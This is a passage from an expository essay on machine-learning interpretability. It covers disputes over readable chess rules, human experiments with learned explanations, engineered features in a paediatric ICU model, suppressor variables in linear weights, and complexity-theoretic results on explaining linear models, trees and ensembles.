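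Shapiro had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. ID3 could rebuild his grouped solution from 61 examples. When he removed the groups and trained 66 trees on the same examples, the trees classified an average of only about 72% of positions correctly, compared with 62% for calling every position a win. He estimated that the grouping supplied 84% of the solution's classifying power, though he acknowledged that ID3's difficulty with many features at once might explain part of the loss. The two findings are compatible because the groups made up for missing data when Shapiro's trees had only 61 examples, whereas Induct had all 3,196 combinations to learn from.

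Gaines and Shapiro also disagreed about readability. Shapiro had presented the nine trees as a success, but Gaines called them "fairly difficult to understand" and called his own diagrams comprehensible. Neither man measured whether anyone could use the trees or the diagrams.

### Rules that taught people, and rules that hurt

Michie had proposed settling such disputes by measuring people's performance instead of relying only on an expert's opinion that a rule looks clear. Under his criterion of ultra-strong machine learning, a program must give people what it has learned in symbolic form, such as rules, and they must then perform measurably better at the task.

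Muggleton and colleagues were the first to show, in 2018, that people did better on new examples if they saw a logical rule that a program had learned from a set of examples. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and colleagues then looked for cases in which such rules do harm.

The researchers first tried noughts and crosses, with British undergraduates, German schoolchildren and online workers, and found no consistent effect. Many adults already played well, and the schoolchildren seemed overwhelmed by the amount of information. They therefore disguised the game. In their Island Game, players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands, and a player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The winning combinations correspond exactly to the lines in noughts and crosses, but few people would notice.

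A program learned rules for positions that the player can win in one, two or three moves. The rules use the concept of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a winning line whose third place is empty. To win in two moves, the player makes a move that leaves them with two pairs and the opponent with none, since the opponent can block only one pair. To win in three, the player makes a move that leaves them with exactly one pair, so that after the opponent blocks it, the player has no pair but can win in two moves.

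Participants chose a move in 15 positions, five of each kind, then trained on nine and took another 15-position test. During training, everyone learned which of two moves was correct. Half also saw an explanation in words and pictures that the researchers had produced from the program's rules. Of the 90 online workers, the main analysis covered 58 whose scores on the first test were close to average, 29 in each group.

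On two-move wins, the group with explanations ended up ahead (p = 0.028; chance alone would produce a difference this large in about 3% of such experiments). On one-move wins, the explanations made no difference. On three-move wins, the groups started out equal and the one with explanations got worse (p = 0.005), so its members would have done better learning alone. A further sample of 13 students was too small and too uneven to confirm any of these results.

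Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with a cognitive window that has two limits. One is on the work of applying a rule, which they estimate by counting the symbols a person has to process. A board with nine fields counts as 10, one for the board and one for each field. Finding a single legal move counts as 34: 12 for the question (the board, the unknown result and the move), 21 for the answer, which contains the boards before and after the move, and 1 for finishing. An explanation is useless if following it takes as much work as solving the problem directly. This was true of one-move wins, where the player only has to spot the winning place. For two-move wins, the player can count pairs instead of imagining the opponent's replies.

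The other limit concerns learning the rule in the first place. The researchers treat a learner as someone searching through possible rules, and they calculate the number of candidates as

B = mⁿ × p^((1+j)n)

Here n is the number of clauses in the rule, m is the number of templates that a clause can follow (4 in this game), p is the number of basic concepts (2), and j is the largest number of conditions in a clause (2). There are then 1,024 candidate rules with two clauses and about a million with four. The three-move rule has seven clauses when written out in full, so it is one of about 34 billion candidates. On this account, a rule beyond the learner's limit does harm because people learn only part of it and play by that part.

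The researchers took the limits from participants' descriptions of their strategies. The online workers could describe about two clauses of the three-move rule, and the students about four. None of the 86 written answers about three-move wins described the strategy completely and unambiguously. However, the window is supposed to explain the results of the same experiment that produced these answers, so the exact limits need to be tested on other games and other people.

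The harm doesn't depend on the formula. The three-move rule is tiny by computational standards, and the explanation followed the rule the program actually used, so it wasn't a misleading summary of a black box. But the readers were beginners who had nine training positions and a session designed to last no more than an hour. Some might have mastered the rule with more time. Ai and colleagues suggest teaching such a strategy in stages, starting with short explanations of its sub-goals.

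## A hospital model with 1,040 engineered inputs

Shapiro's experts chose features that chess players would recognize. Elsewhere in machine learning, engineers often choose features because they raise accuracy, which a feature can do even if no one understands it. Linear models depend on such features more than neural networks do, because a linear model can only weight its inputs and add them up. Lipton concluded that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep neural networks, citing a single study of hospital records as evidence.

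In *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*, Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016) tried to diagnose children in intensive care from their charts. The records covered 10,401 stays of at least 12 hours at Children's Hospital Los Angeles and included 13 kinds of measurement, such as heart rate, temperature, blood glucose and urine output. The models had to predict which of 128 diagnoses each child had received, about two on average.

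### From 13 measurements to 1,040 features

The charts had many gaps. Staff typically recorded vital signs about once an hour but took blood for tests only once a day, so when the researchers divided each stay into hours, most hours had no glucose reading. The gaps carry information because staff decide what to measure partly by how ill a child seems.

A simple way to use this information is to add a missingness indicator for each reading, which is 1 if the reading is missing and 0 if it isn't. In a linear model this achieves little, because it only lets the model replace every missing value of a given reading with the same substitute, whatever else the chart contains. Suppose the weight on heart rate is 0.02 per beat and the weight on its indicator is 1.8. If the program enters a missing heart rate as zero, the two terms together contribute 1.8, the same as a heart rate of 90.

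A recurrent neural network, or RNN, processes a sequence one step at a time and carries forward an internal summary of the earlier steps, so it can treat the same missing measurement differently in different patients. Lipton and colleagues write that the network might infer that one patient's heart rate is missing because the patient went for a walk, and another's because of an emergency.

To give the linear model some of the same information, the researchers computed features by hand. Twelve summarize the readings of one measurement:

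- the first reading, the last reading and the difference between them
- the highest and lowest readings
- the mean and standard deviation
- the median and the 25th and 75th percentiles
- the slope and intercept of the straight line that fits the readings best

Eight more inputs describe the gaps in the readings. They include whether staff ever took the measurement, the share of hours without a reading, how often readings switched between present and missing, and how far into the stay the first and last readings came.

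The researchers computed all of these for four periods: the whole stay, its first 12 hours, its last 12 hours and the time between those two. For short stays, they used the middle 12 hours as the fourth period, so the periods could overlap. That makes 4 × 12 × 13 = 624 measurement features and 4 × 8 × 13 = 416 missing-data features, or 1,040 in all.

### One value for two opposite patients

The standard deviation of a missingness indicator is probably the hardest of these features to read. If a share p of the hours has no reading, the indicator's mean is p and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)). For blood glucose, this gives:

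| Hours without a reading | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 |

If staff checked one child's glucose nearly every hour and hardly ever checked another's, both children get the same value, 0.3. This makes the feature useful to a linear model, because it lets the model represent an effect that rises and then falls as the gaps between checks increase.

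Suppose the model gives this feature a weight of 2. A doctor can't take that to mean that more gaps raise the risk, because beyond 50% they lower the feature's value. Nor can the doctor use the textbook interpretation of a coefficient, the change in the output when one feature rises by one unit and the others stay the same, because the standard deviation can't change while the mean stays the same. To see how gaps in the glucose readings affect the output, the doctor would have to combine the weights on the mean and the standard deviation into one curve, and then account for the features based on the number of switches and the timing of the readings.

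Other features are easy to understand but redundant. Suppose that only the rise in a child's temperature matters, so the score should go up by the last reading minus the first. The model can do this with a weight of 1 on the difference, or with weights of −1 on the first reading and 1 on the last. The researchers' training procedure penalizes the sum of the squared weights, so with all three features on the same scale it would give −1/3 to the first reading, 1/3 to the last and 2/3 to the difference. All three versions make identical predictions, but a reader who looks up "last temperature" would find a weight of 0, 1 or 1/3, depending on the version.

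### What the extra features bought

Lipton and colleagues scored the models in two ways. Micro AUC treats every pairing of a child with a diagnosis as a separate case and pools them all. Macro AUC scores each diagnosis separately and averages the results. A model that ignores the chart and gives each diagnosis its overall frequency gets 0.713 on the micro version, because some diagnoses are much more common than others, and 0.5 on the macro version. The results are now of historical interest, but they show what the features were worth at the time:

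| Model | Inputs | Micro AUC | Macro AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, hourly readings and gaps | 936 | 0.824 | 0.744 |
| Logistic regression, engineered features | 1,040 | 0.847 | 0.775 |
| Ordinary neural network, engineered features | 1,040 | 0.867 | 0.816 |
| Recurrent network, hourly readings and gaps | 26 per hour | 0.873 | 0.825 |

The engineered features closed a little under half of the gap between logistic regression and the recurrent network by micro AUC, and less than two-fifths of it by macro AUC. The two middle rows use the same features and differ only in the type of model, so the linear form lowered micro AUC by about 0.02. The first and last rows are harder to compare because the models with 936 inputs used three 12-hour extracts of each stay, while the recurrent network could process all of it.

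The linear model was already too large to work through by hand with 936 inputs, and feature engineering added only 11%, bringing the total to 1,040. It mainly changed what the inputs mean, from "heart rate in the seventh hour" to "standard deviation of the missingness of heart rate in the last 12 hours". A model with inputs like the second loses decomposability, Lipton's term for every part having an intuitive meaning.

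The engineered features don't make the model entirely opaque, though. The researchers tried to keep them simple and intuitive, and some are probably easier for a doctor to understand than the hourly readings. For example, a sick child's highest temperature in the last 12 hours is a more natural thing to ask about than twelve separate weights on hourly temperatures. Lipton's case would be stronger if the most convoluted features had produced most of the gain in accuracy, but the measurement features alone brought logistic regression to 0.840, and adding the missing-data features raised it to 0.847.

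### Familiar inputs and hidden uses

The recurrent network's inputs were simply each hour's readings and whether staff had taken them. Lipton argues that this gives a deep network an advantage, because its features are at least meaningful and people can sensibly reason about them afterwards. But people can't tell how the network uses these familiar inputs just by knowing what they are.

In one version of the hospital study, the researchers filled the gaps with zeros and left out the missing-data indicators. The recurrent network did slightly better with zeros (0.866) than with each gap filled by the previous reading (0.860), although logistic regression and the ordinary network did worse. The researchers suspect that the recurrent network had learned to recognize zeros as missing readings. Someone who saw only "heart rate" and "glucose" in the input list would not guess that the network was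 also responding to when staff took the readings.

The gaps can matter a great deal for some diagnoses. For children with end-stage kidney disease, a recurrent network trained on the gaps alone reached an AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.85 for one trained on the measurements. Like the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records, this signal comes from the care patients receive, and Lipton and colleagues warn that it could change once a hospital acts on the model's predictions. The engineered linear model also used the gaps, but its feature names mention them, so a reader at least knows to ask about them.

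Räz lists four things that make a model harder to grasp: many inputs, many parameters, curved effects and interactions between features. Deep networks usually have all four. The hospital's linear model has many inputs and parameters, but no curved effects or interactions once someone has computed its features. The two models are closer in parameter count than their reputations suggest. The linear model has a weight for each pairing of its 1,040 inputs and 128 diagnoses, about 133,000 in total, and the recurrent network has roughly 227,000 parameters, judging by its published dimensions. However, a doctor interested in one diagnosis needs only 1,040 of the linear model's weights, while nearly all of the network's weights affect every diagnosis.

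Popowski and colleagues write that linear models can be "more opaque than even deep learning models" because of their convoluted features. Lipton made the weaker claim that a linear model with engineered features loses its decomposability. The hospital study supports Lipton's claim, but it doesn't show that the linear model was the more opaque of the two, because nobody asked a doctor to predict, check or explain either one.

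### Readable models and readable variables

Räz accepts that engineered features can compromise interpretability and that a linear model's weights depend heavily on which features it includes. He replies that these problems make it harder to use the model to understand the world, not harder to understand the model itself.

Whether this reply works depends on where the model begins. The function from the 1,040 features to the risk score is linear, so anyone who knows what a weighted sum is can grasp its form. But the score isn't a linear function of the child's chart, because some quantities, such as the share of missing hours, are transformed by a curve before they are weighted. Doctors work from the chart, so if they can't say how a change in it would alter the score, they are missing part of what the model does, whether or not it describes the world correctly.

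*Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) handles this better by separating model interpretability, which concerns the structure, from variable interpretability, which concerns whether people understand the variables. Under its definition, a decision rule is interpretable only if it has both. The hospital's linear model has a structure people can follow, apart from its size, but it uses some variables they can't understand. The recurrent network uses understandable variables in a structure people can't follow. By requiring meaningful features, Rudin in effect asks for both kinds of interpretability as well.

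Bearth and colleagues needed the distinction because their method makes the variables harder to interpret. They build small decision trees that assign unemployed people in Switzerland to training programmes, and they want the assignments not to depend on a sensitive attribute such as citizenship. They therefore replace each person's value on a feature with its rank within that person's group. A test in the tree might then be "rank above 0.6 for past earnings", which is hard to apply to a particular person. To make the test readable, they look up which original value has that rank in each group. If 0.6 corresponds to 5,000 francs a month among citizens and 4,200 among foreigners, each group gets its own tree with its own threshold in francs. The variables are familiar again, but there are more trees to read.

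The repair works because each rank within a group corresponds to one original value. It would fail on the hospital model's most awkward feature, where 0.3 can mean that either 10% or 90% of hours have no reading. An engineered feature therefore does less harm if readers can translate it back into something familiar, and it does the most harm if very different cases share one value.

### Weights and units

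Plain features don't guarantee that people will read the weights correctly. Huber, Kovalerchuk and Recaido (2023), in *Visual Knowledge Discovery with General Line Coordinates*, give the example of a rule that diagnoses cancer if

0.3 × size + 0.4 × shape + 0.5 × growth > 10

with the tumour's size in square millimetres and its growth in per cent. Size seems to matter less than growth, because 0.3 is less than 0.5. But if someone measures the size in square centimetres, its weight becomes 30, and the order reverses without any change in the predictions. They conclude that the belief in linear models as always interpretable often rests on a narrow definition of interpretability as computational simplicity.

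They also argue that a weighted sum of unlike quantities has no physical meaning, so doctors should prefer trees and logical rules. This seems too strong. In the courier's formula, the weights turn kilometres and stops into minutes, which can be added. A weight in a risk model similarly turns millimetres into a change in risk. The warning about comparing weights is sound, but analysts can partly address it by putting all features on a common scale, for example by dividing each by its standard deviation. Huber and colleagues object that such remedies introduce further assumptions.

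### A large weight on a channel with no signal

A model with two features in the same unit can still mislead. Brain researchers often train linear models to detect a mental state, such as imagining a hand movement, from many measurement channels, such as electrodes on the scalp or points in a brain scan. Many then assume that the channels with large weights are where the brain activity occurs. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, call this a widespread misconception and use a small example to show why it is wrong.

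Suppose channel 1 records the signal of interest plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, and channel 2 records only the heartbeat:

x₁ = signal + heartbeat
x₂ = heartbeat

Four moments might look like this:

| Signal | Heartbeat | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Channel 2 alone carries no information about the signal, because it takes the values 5 and 2 equally often whether the signal is on or off. But the best model is x₁ − x₂, which recovers the signal perfectly and gives both channels weights of the same size. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable, because the model uses it to suppress noise in another feature.

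A suppressor can even get more weight than the informative input. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, channel 1 has a correlation of 0.83 with the condition that the model should detect, and channel 2 has almost none (0.04). The optimal linear model is proportional to x₁ + 2x₂, which gives channel 2 twice the weight of channel 1 and raises the correlation to 0.92. When noise raises channel 2 by one unit, it lowers channel 1 by two on average, so adding channel 2 twice cancels much of the noise.

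The problem shrinks if the suppressor measures the noise poorly. In the heartbeat example, if half of the variation in channel 2 were random measurement error, the best weight on it would be half the size of the weight on channel 1. How badly a set of weights misleads therefore depends on the noise in the data, which the formula doesn't show.

The formula x₁ − x₂ is about as simple as a model can be, and anyone can predict its output. The weight of −1 correctly describes the model, since raising x₂ by one lowers the output by one, but it is a mistake to treat the weight as evidence about x₂ itself. When Lipton defined decomposability, he suggested that readers could take a linear model's parameters as strengths of association between each feature and the outcome. In the heartbeat example, the association between x₂ and the outcome is zero. Räz's distinction fits this case better than it fits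 engineered features, because people can understand the model fully and still draw a false conclusion about the brain.

### Maps of the brain

Such a conclusion could be dangerous. Haufe and colleagues imagine a surgeon who uses a classifier's weights to decide where to cut, and so removes the wrong tissue and leaves behind the tissue that should have been removed.

They propose a correction for linear models. Instead of reading the weight of a channel, one calculates how strongly the channel varies together with the model's output ŝ:

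aⱼ = Cov(xⱼ, ŝ) / Var(ŝ)

In the heartbeat example, this gives 1 for channel 1 and 0 for channel 2, which correctly locates the signal.

To test the correction, they simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels arranged in a square. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a much stronger disturbance appeared in the upper left and upper right. They trained three versions of logistic regression and compared each map of weights with the true map of the signal. The correlation was 0.44 for the version with no penalty on its weights and 0.76 for the version that penalizes large ones. All three versions put large weights in the upper right corner, where there was no signal. After correction, the correlations were between 0.96 and 0.99.

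The remaining version sets many weights to zero, and researchers often choose it to get a more readable model. Its map reached only 0.65. It was the simplest of the three by the usual measure, the number of non-zero weights, but its weights gave a worse picture of the signal than those of the version that kept weights small. Haufe and colleagues explain that a model with few non-zero weights may be extracting a signal present in many channels, and that a model with many non-zero weights may be extracting a signal present in only a few.

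With real recordings nobody knows the true map, so the evidence is less direct. The researchers recorded the scalp activity of a person resting with closed eyes and extracted five components of the alpha rhythm, a strong oscillation of about ten cycles per second. A single source inside the brain could explain each corrected map almost perfectly, with correlations of at least 0.96, compared with 0.27 to 0.56 for the raw weights. The raw weights also peaked over the middle of the head for all five components, although some of the components came from the back. In scans of a monkey's visual cortex, the raw weights were less misleading, as they were noisy but highest in roughly the right place.

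The correction can't separate brain processes that occur together, and it is only as good as the model's extraction of the signal, but it has become routine in the field. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it because raw weights can fall on sources that merely help to cancel noise. The study then uses only the size of each corrected value, because arbitrary choices, such as how the two classes are labelled, can still affect its sign. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies the same correction to connections between brain regions. In these studies, people read the result of a further calculation rather than the linear model's coefficients, much as they would with a post-hoc explanation of a network.

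### Suppressors in medicine, and the risk of editing them

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) describes how the same thing can happen in a diagnosis. Suppose a disease is equally common in men and women and raises a blood marker by 3 units, but the healthy level is 10 in women and 14 in men. A good model is

score = marker − 4 × male

and a score above 11.5 indicates the disease. Healthy people of either sex score 10 and ill people score 13. The weight of −4 looks as if being male protected against the disease, when in fact it only removes the difference in healthy levels.

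The example complicates an advantage Caruana's team claimed for readable models, that an expert can find and correct a suspicious term. A doctor who knows that men get this disease as often as women might set the weight on "male" to zero. Healthy men would then score 14, and the model would diagnose every man as ill. To an expert, the sex weight looks as wrong as the asthma weight in the pneumonia model, but only the asthma weight needs changing. To know this, the doctor has to understand how the marker relates to sex as well as how sex relates to the disease.

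Neural networks have the same problem, because they can use suppressors too, and the tools used to explain networks often misreport the role of suppressors. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reports that several popular methods systematically assign importance to suppressor variables. An explanation of what would have to change for a different result may therefore name a suppressor, even though changing it would have no effect on the real outcome. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) also starts from the x₁ − x₂ example and explores ways to explain more complex models without this error. By contrast, *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) shows mathematically that the correction by Haufe and colleagues gives a suppressor no importance in the linear case it studies. Lipton had counted the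 explanations people can extract from a deep network as a point in its favour. These results weaken that point, at least when the explanation is a list of important inputs.

### A vaccination weight that changes sign

A coefficient can also mislead because of a feature that the model leaves out. An invented population shows how the vaccination weight in Lipton's flu example can change sign. Take 1,000 older and 1,000 younger people, and suppose that 800 of the older ones and 200 of the younger ones have had the vaccine. Their risks of flu are:

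| | Not vaccinated | Vaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 20% | 15% |
| Younger | 8% | 3% |

The vaccine lowers everyone's risk by 5 percentage points. But of the 1,000 vaccinated people, 120 older and 6 younger ones catch flu, which is 12.6%. Of the 1,000 unvaccinated people, 40 older and 64 younger ones do, which is 10.4%. A linear model with vaccination as its only feature is therefore

risk in % = 10.4 + 2.2 × vaccinated

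and a model that also includes age is

risk in % = 8 + 12 × older − 5 × vaccinated

Both formulas are correct. The shorter one describes how often vaccinated and unvaccinated people catch flu, and the longer one compares people of the same age group. The shorter one is simpler by any computational measure and uses a familiar feature, but it would lead a reader to think that the vaccine causes flu. To avoid this mistake, the reader has to think of age, which is not in the formula.

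The sign of a single weight means even less when a model has many related features. The hospital model has 48 summaries of each child's heart-rate readings, twelve for each of four periods, and each weight depends on the other 47. If the weight on the mean heart rate in the last 12 hours were negative, a doctor could not tell from that alone whether a faster heart rate raised or lowered the predicted risk.

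## Adding two linear models: what complexity theory measures

Shapiro and Gaines disagreed about whether the same nine chess trees were readable, and nobody asked a doctor to work with the hospital model. One way to avoid relying on opinions is to measure something that can be proved mathematically. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out how hard it is for a computer to answer a few questions that people might ask about a model's decision. If the answers are easy to compute for one type of model and hard for another, the first type counts as more interpretable for those questions.

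### Three questions about a loan

Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel (2025), in *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models*, give an example with five yes-or-no features that is small enough to work through by hand. Dressed up as a loan decision, it looks like this:

| Feature | Points for "yes" | This applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job | 5 | yes |
| Owns a home | 1 | no |
| Missed payments | −3 | no |
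| Savings | 2 | yes |
| Another loan | −1 | yes |

The bank lends to anyone with at least 5 points. This applicant has 5 + 2 − 1 = 6 and gets the loan.

*What is the smallest number of features that would have to change to reverse the decision?* Here the answer is one, because without the job the applicant would have 1 point.

Theorists call a set of features a sufficient reason if it guarantees the decision whatever the other features are, and they ask how small such a set can be. The job and the clean payment record are not enough, because someone with both but no home, no savings and another loan would have only 4 points. Adding savings raises the worst possible total to 6, so the smallest sufficient reason has three features.

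*If only some features are known, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to the same decision?* With the job and the clean record fixed, the other three features can be filled in eight ways, and seven lead to approval of the loan.

### Fast, hard and harder

With five features, a computer can try all 32 combinations, but 100 features have about 10³⁰, so it needs a faster method. Computer scientists count a method as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. Assuming the standard conjecture that P ≠ NP, no method for solving an NP-hard problem is fast in every case. An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard problem for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. For a coNP-complete problem, it can quickly check a proposed counterexample instead.

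Theorists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would stay hard even for a machine that solved every NP-complete problem instantly. They believe #P-complete problems, which require counting solutions, are harder still.

Barceló and colleagues proved the following:

| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
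| Is this set a sufficient reason? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| Number of completions | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The first column also covers diagrams in which the branches of a tree can merge again.

A computer can answer the first three questions efficiently for a linear model because it can rank the features by how much each supports the decision. For the loan applicant, the job supports it by 5 points, the clean record by 3 and the savings by 2, while the lack of a home and the other loan each count against it by 1. To find the fewest changes that reverse the decision, the computer changes features from the top of the list until the decision flips. It finds the fewest features that guarantee the decision by fixing their values in the same order. Ranking doesn't help with the counting question, which depends on which combinations of features reach the threshold. Barceló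 and colleagues show that counting them is as hard as counting the ways to fill a knapsack without exceeding a weight limit.

For a decision tree, counting the inputs that get a given answer is easy. An endpoint three yes-or-no tests down covers an eighth of all possible inputs, so the computer adds up the shares of the endpoints with that answer. The path a case follows is also a sufficient reason for its answer, but a shorter reason may exist, and finding the shortest is hard. A sufficient reason has to rule out every path to the opposite answer, and one feature may rule out several paths, so the computer has to find the smallest set of features that together rule out all of them.

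Finding the smallest sufficient reason is therefore easier for linear models than for trees, while counting is easier for trees. Every question is easier for both than for neural networks, except that counting is in the same class for linear models and networks. This mostly agrees with the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than networks, but it doesn't give an overall ranking of trees and linear models. Using a finer classification and some further assumptions, Barceló and colleagues also show that the first question is harder for deep networks than for shallow ones, for example with 36 layers compared with 6.

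Counting is easier in practice than these results suggest. If a linear model's weights are small whole numbers, a computer can keep a tally of how many combinations reach each total. For any model, including a neural network, it can estimate the share of combinations that leave the decision unchanged by filling in the unknown features at random. By a formula that Subercaseaux and colleagues use, about 18,400 random trials are enough to estimate this share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however many features there are, and few loan applicants would need a more exact figure.

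### Two linear models that vote

An ensemble combines several models, often by having each one vote. If a bank added the scores of two linear models, it would just get another linear model, with the two sets of weights added together. Voting is different because it uses only each model's yes-or-no answer and discards the score.

In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) prove that two voting linear models are enough to make the questions intractable. Their proof uses subset sum, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to exactly a given target.

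Take the numbers 3, 7, 12 and 14 and the target 19. The two models share four yes-or-no features, one for each number, and both add up the numbers whose features are on. Model 1 outputs yes if the total is below 18.5, and Model 2 outputs yes if it is above 19.5. The ensemble outputs yes if either model does, so it outputs no only when the total is exactly 19.

When every feature is switched off, the total is 0 and the output is yes. Finding out whether any change could reverse that output requires looking for numbers that add up to 19, here 7 and 12. With a list of 100 long numbers, the same question can be infeasible for a computer to answer. For a single linear model, a computer would only have to set each feature to the value that lowers the score. But these two models have opposite weights, so a change that moves one closer to no moves the other closer to yes.

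Ensembles of trees behave differently:

| Question | One linear model | Two linear models | One tree | A few trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes | fast | NP-complete | fast | fast |
| Is this set a sufficient reason? | fast | coNP-complete | fast | fast |
| Smallest sufficient reason | fast | intractable | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Number of completions | #P-complete | #P-complete | fast | fast |

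Finding the smallest sufficient reason is already intractable with two linear models, because checking whether the output is guaranteed with no features fixed is the subset-sum question again. Five models are enough for the problem to reach the harder class Σ₂ᵖ.

A few trees remain manageable because each one divides the inputs into a limited number of regions. Three trees with 50 endpoints each have at most 50³ = 125,000 combinations of endpoints, and a computer can go through them all. With 100 such trees, there could be about 10¹⁷⁰ combinations. Bassan and colleagues show that large ensembles stay intractable even if every tree has a small fixed size. They therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter. That is sensible advice for writing explanation software, but it could be bad for people who want to read the trees, since deep ones can have thousands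 of nodes.

The ensemble from the proof shows how different the two kinds of difficulty are. Its full rule is to output yes unless the chosen numbers add up to exactly 19. Anyone who can add can predict its output for any input, so it passes the test of forward simulation. But when the list of numbers is long, a computer can't always quickly find what would reverse the output. The proof also needs the numbers themselves to be long. With weights as small as those in the loan example, a computer could answer the question quickly by listing every pair of totals that the two models can reach.

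### Curves, thresholds and whole models

Additive models like the one for pneumonia are popular because people can look at their curves. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, studied versions with one curve per feature and no pair terms. If each feature has only a few possible values, a computer can quickly find the fewest changes and the smallest sufficient reason. If features vary continuously, the difficulty depends on how the curves are built. Both tasks remain fast for splines, smooth curves made of short polynomial pieces, but become intractable if each curve comes from a neural network or from many small trees, as in Explainable Boosting Machines.

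The task is hard because the computer has to determine each curve's highest and lowest points, and in the worst case a curve may have a spike too narrow to find. A doctor looking at a printed chart sees those points at a glance. The doctor might miss a narrow spike, but most people would still call the chart readable.

Even the form of the output can change the complexity class. SHAP, which divides a prediction into a contribution from each feature, is fast to compute for additive models with splines if the output is a number such as a risk score. If a threshold turns the score into a yes or no, computing the exact contributions becomes #P-complete, although the model's curves are the same.

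*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) reports an even less intuitive result about sets of features that guarantee an output with a chosen probability, such as 95%, and from which nothing can be dropped. Finding such a set for one prediction is NP-hard even for a decision tree, but finding one that works on average across a whole model is fast even for a neural network, if the average is taken over a fixed dataset.

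In the loan example, seven of eight possible applicants with the job and the clean record get the loan. Among those who also have another loan, the share falls to three of four. An extra feature can thus lower the probability for one person, so a computer can't rely on adding or removing features one at a time to explain a single prediction. Averaged over everyone, extra features never lower the probability. But the result for a whole network is only a list of features that are usually enough to determine its output, and the list doesn't show how the network uses them.

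### Easy to compute, hard to use

Barceló and colleagues describe their work as "a study of the correlation between a formal notion and the folk wisdom". They do not present their measure as the right definition of interpretability, since most definitions refer to people. They also point out that their results depend on the questions chosen and concern the worst case. A type of model can be intractable in general even if most of the models people build are easy to analyse. And a computer can try all 1,024 inputs to a model with ten yes-or-no features, even if larger models of the same type are intractable.

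A fast computation can also produce an answer too long for a person to use. Subercaseaux and colleagues describe a linear model with 1,000 yes-or-no features, where the first has a weight of 1,000, the others have a weight of 1 each, and the threshold is 1,250. If all the features are "yes", the smallest sufficient reason contains the first feature and any 250 of the others. A computer can find these 251 features by sorting the features by weight, but a person couldn't keep them all in mind. Yet if the other features are independent and equally likely to be "yes" or "no", fixing only the first feature at "yes" gives the same output with a probability of at least 0.999999.

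Such examples have led researchers to give up certainty for shorter explanations. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, imagine a loan approval that takes six conditions to guarantee, including income, debt, citizenship and length of employment. Of the applicants who meet two of these conditions, an income of at least 65,000 and debt payments of no more than 30% of income, 98% might be approved. The user chooses the maximum number of conditions, and the software looks for the set with the fewest exceptions. Subercaseaux and colleagues prove that a computer can find such short reasons quickly for linear models if the user lets the required probability vary slightly. For decision trees, the same task is intractable under standard assumptions.

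All these methods measure an explanation by the number of features in it. The standard deviation of a missingness indicator from the hospital model would count as one feature, just as a patient's age would. A sufficient reason could therefore be short, exact and quick to compute but mean nothing to the doctor who receives it.

### When people have to do the search

Computational hardness matters more directly when people must solve the problem themselves. In *Tractable cognition*, van Rooij (2003) examines the thesis that only functions a computer could calculate efficiently can describe how minds work, because brains also have limited time and space. Experiments are still needed to test whether people find computationally hard problems difficult.

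*Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance* (Franco, Doroc and colleagues, 2022) compared three NP-complete puzzles. In one, people had 40 seconds to decide whether a route of a given length could connect 20 cities. In another, they had up to 110 seconds to decide whether some setting of five switches could light every bulb. In the third, from an earlier experiment, they had 25 seconds to decide whether some of six items could reach a minimum value without exceeding a weight limit. People answered 83% to 87% correctly on average.

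Some puzzles had constraints so loose or so tight that the answer was nearly always the same. Others had constraints in between, and computer programs need the most time for these. People were less accurate on the in-between puzzles in all three tasks, and slower in the two tasks where they could set their own pace. Puzzle size can't explain this, because every route puzzle had 20 cities and every packing puzzle had six items. In the bulb puzzles, more bulbs made people slower but had no clear effect on their accuracy.

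*How Humans Solve Complex Problems* reports a similar result for people who had to find the best way to fill a knapsack. A simple strategy is to keep adding the item with the most value for its weight. People succeeded less often when they had to try out combinations of more items before this strategy could complete the best solution. An earlier study with 124 participants had found the same. According to *Uncertainty and computational complexity*, participants in one such experiment had five minutes for each problem with 10 to 12 items but almost never used the full time.

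These experiments measured how hard individual puzzles were, whereas the theorems concern the worst case for a whole type of model. No participant had to explain a model's decision, so the experiments can't confirm that people find linear models easier than trees on one question and harder on another. But they make it likely that an applicant working out which changes would reverse a decision will do worse when that search is harder for a computer.

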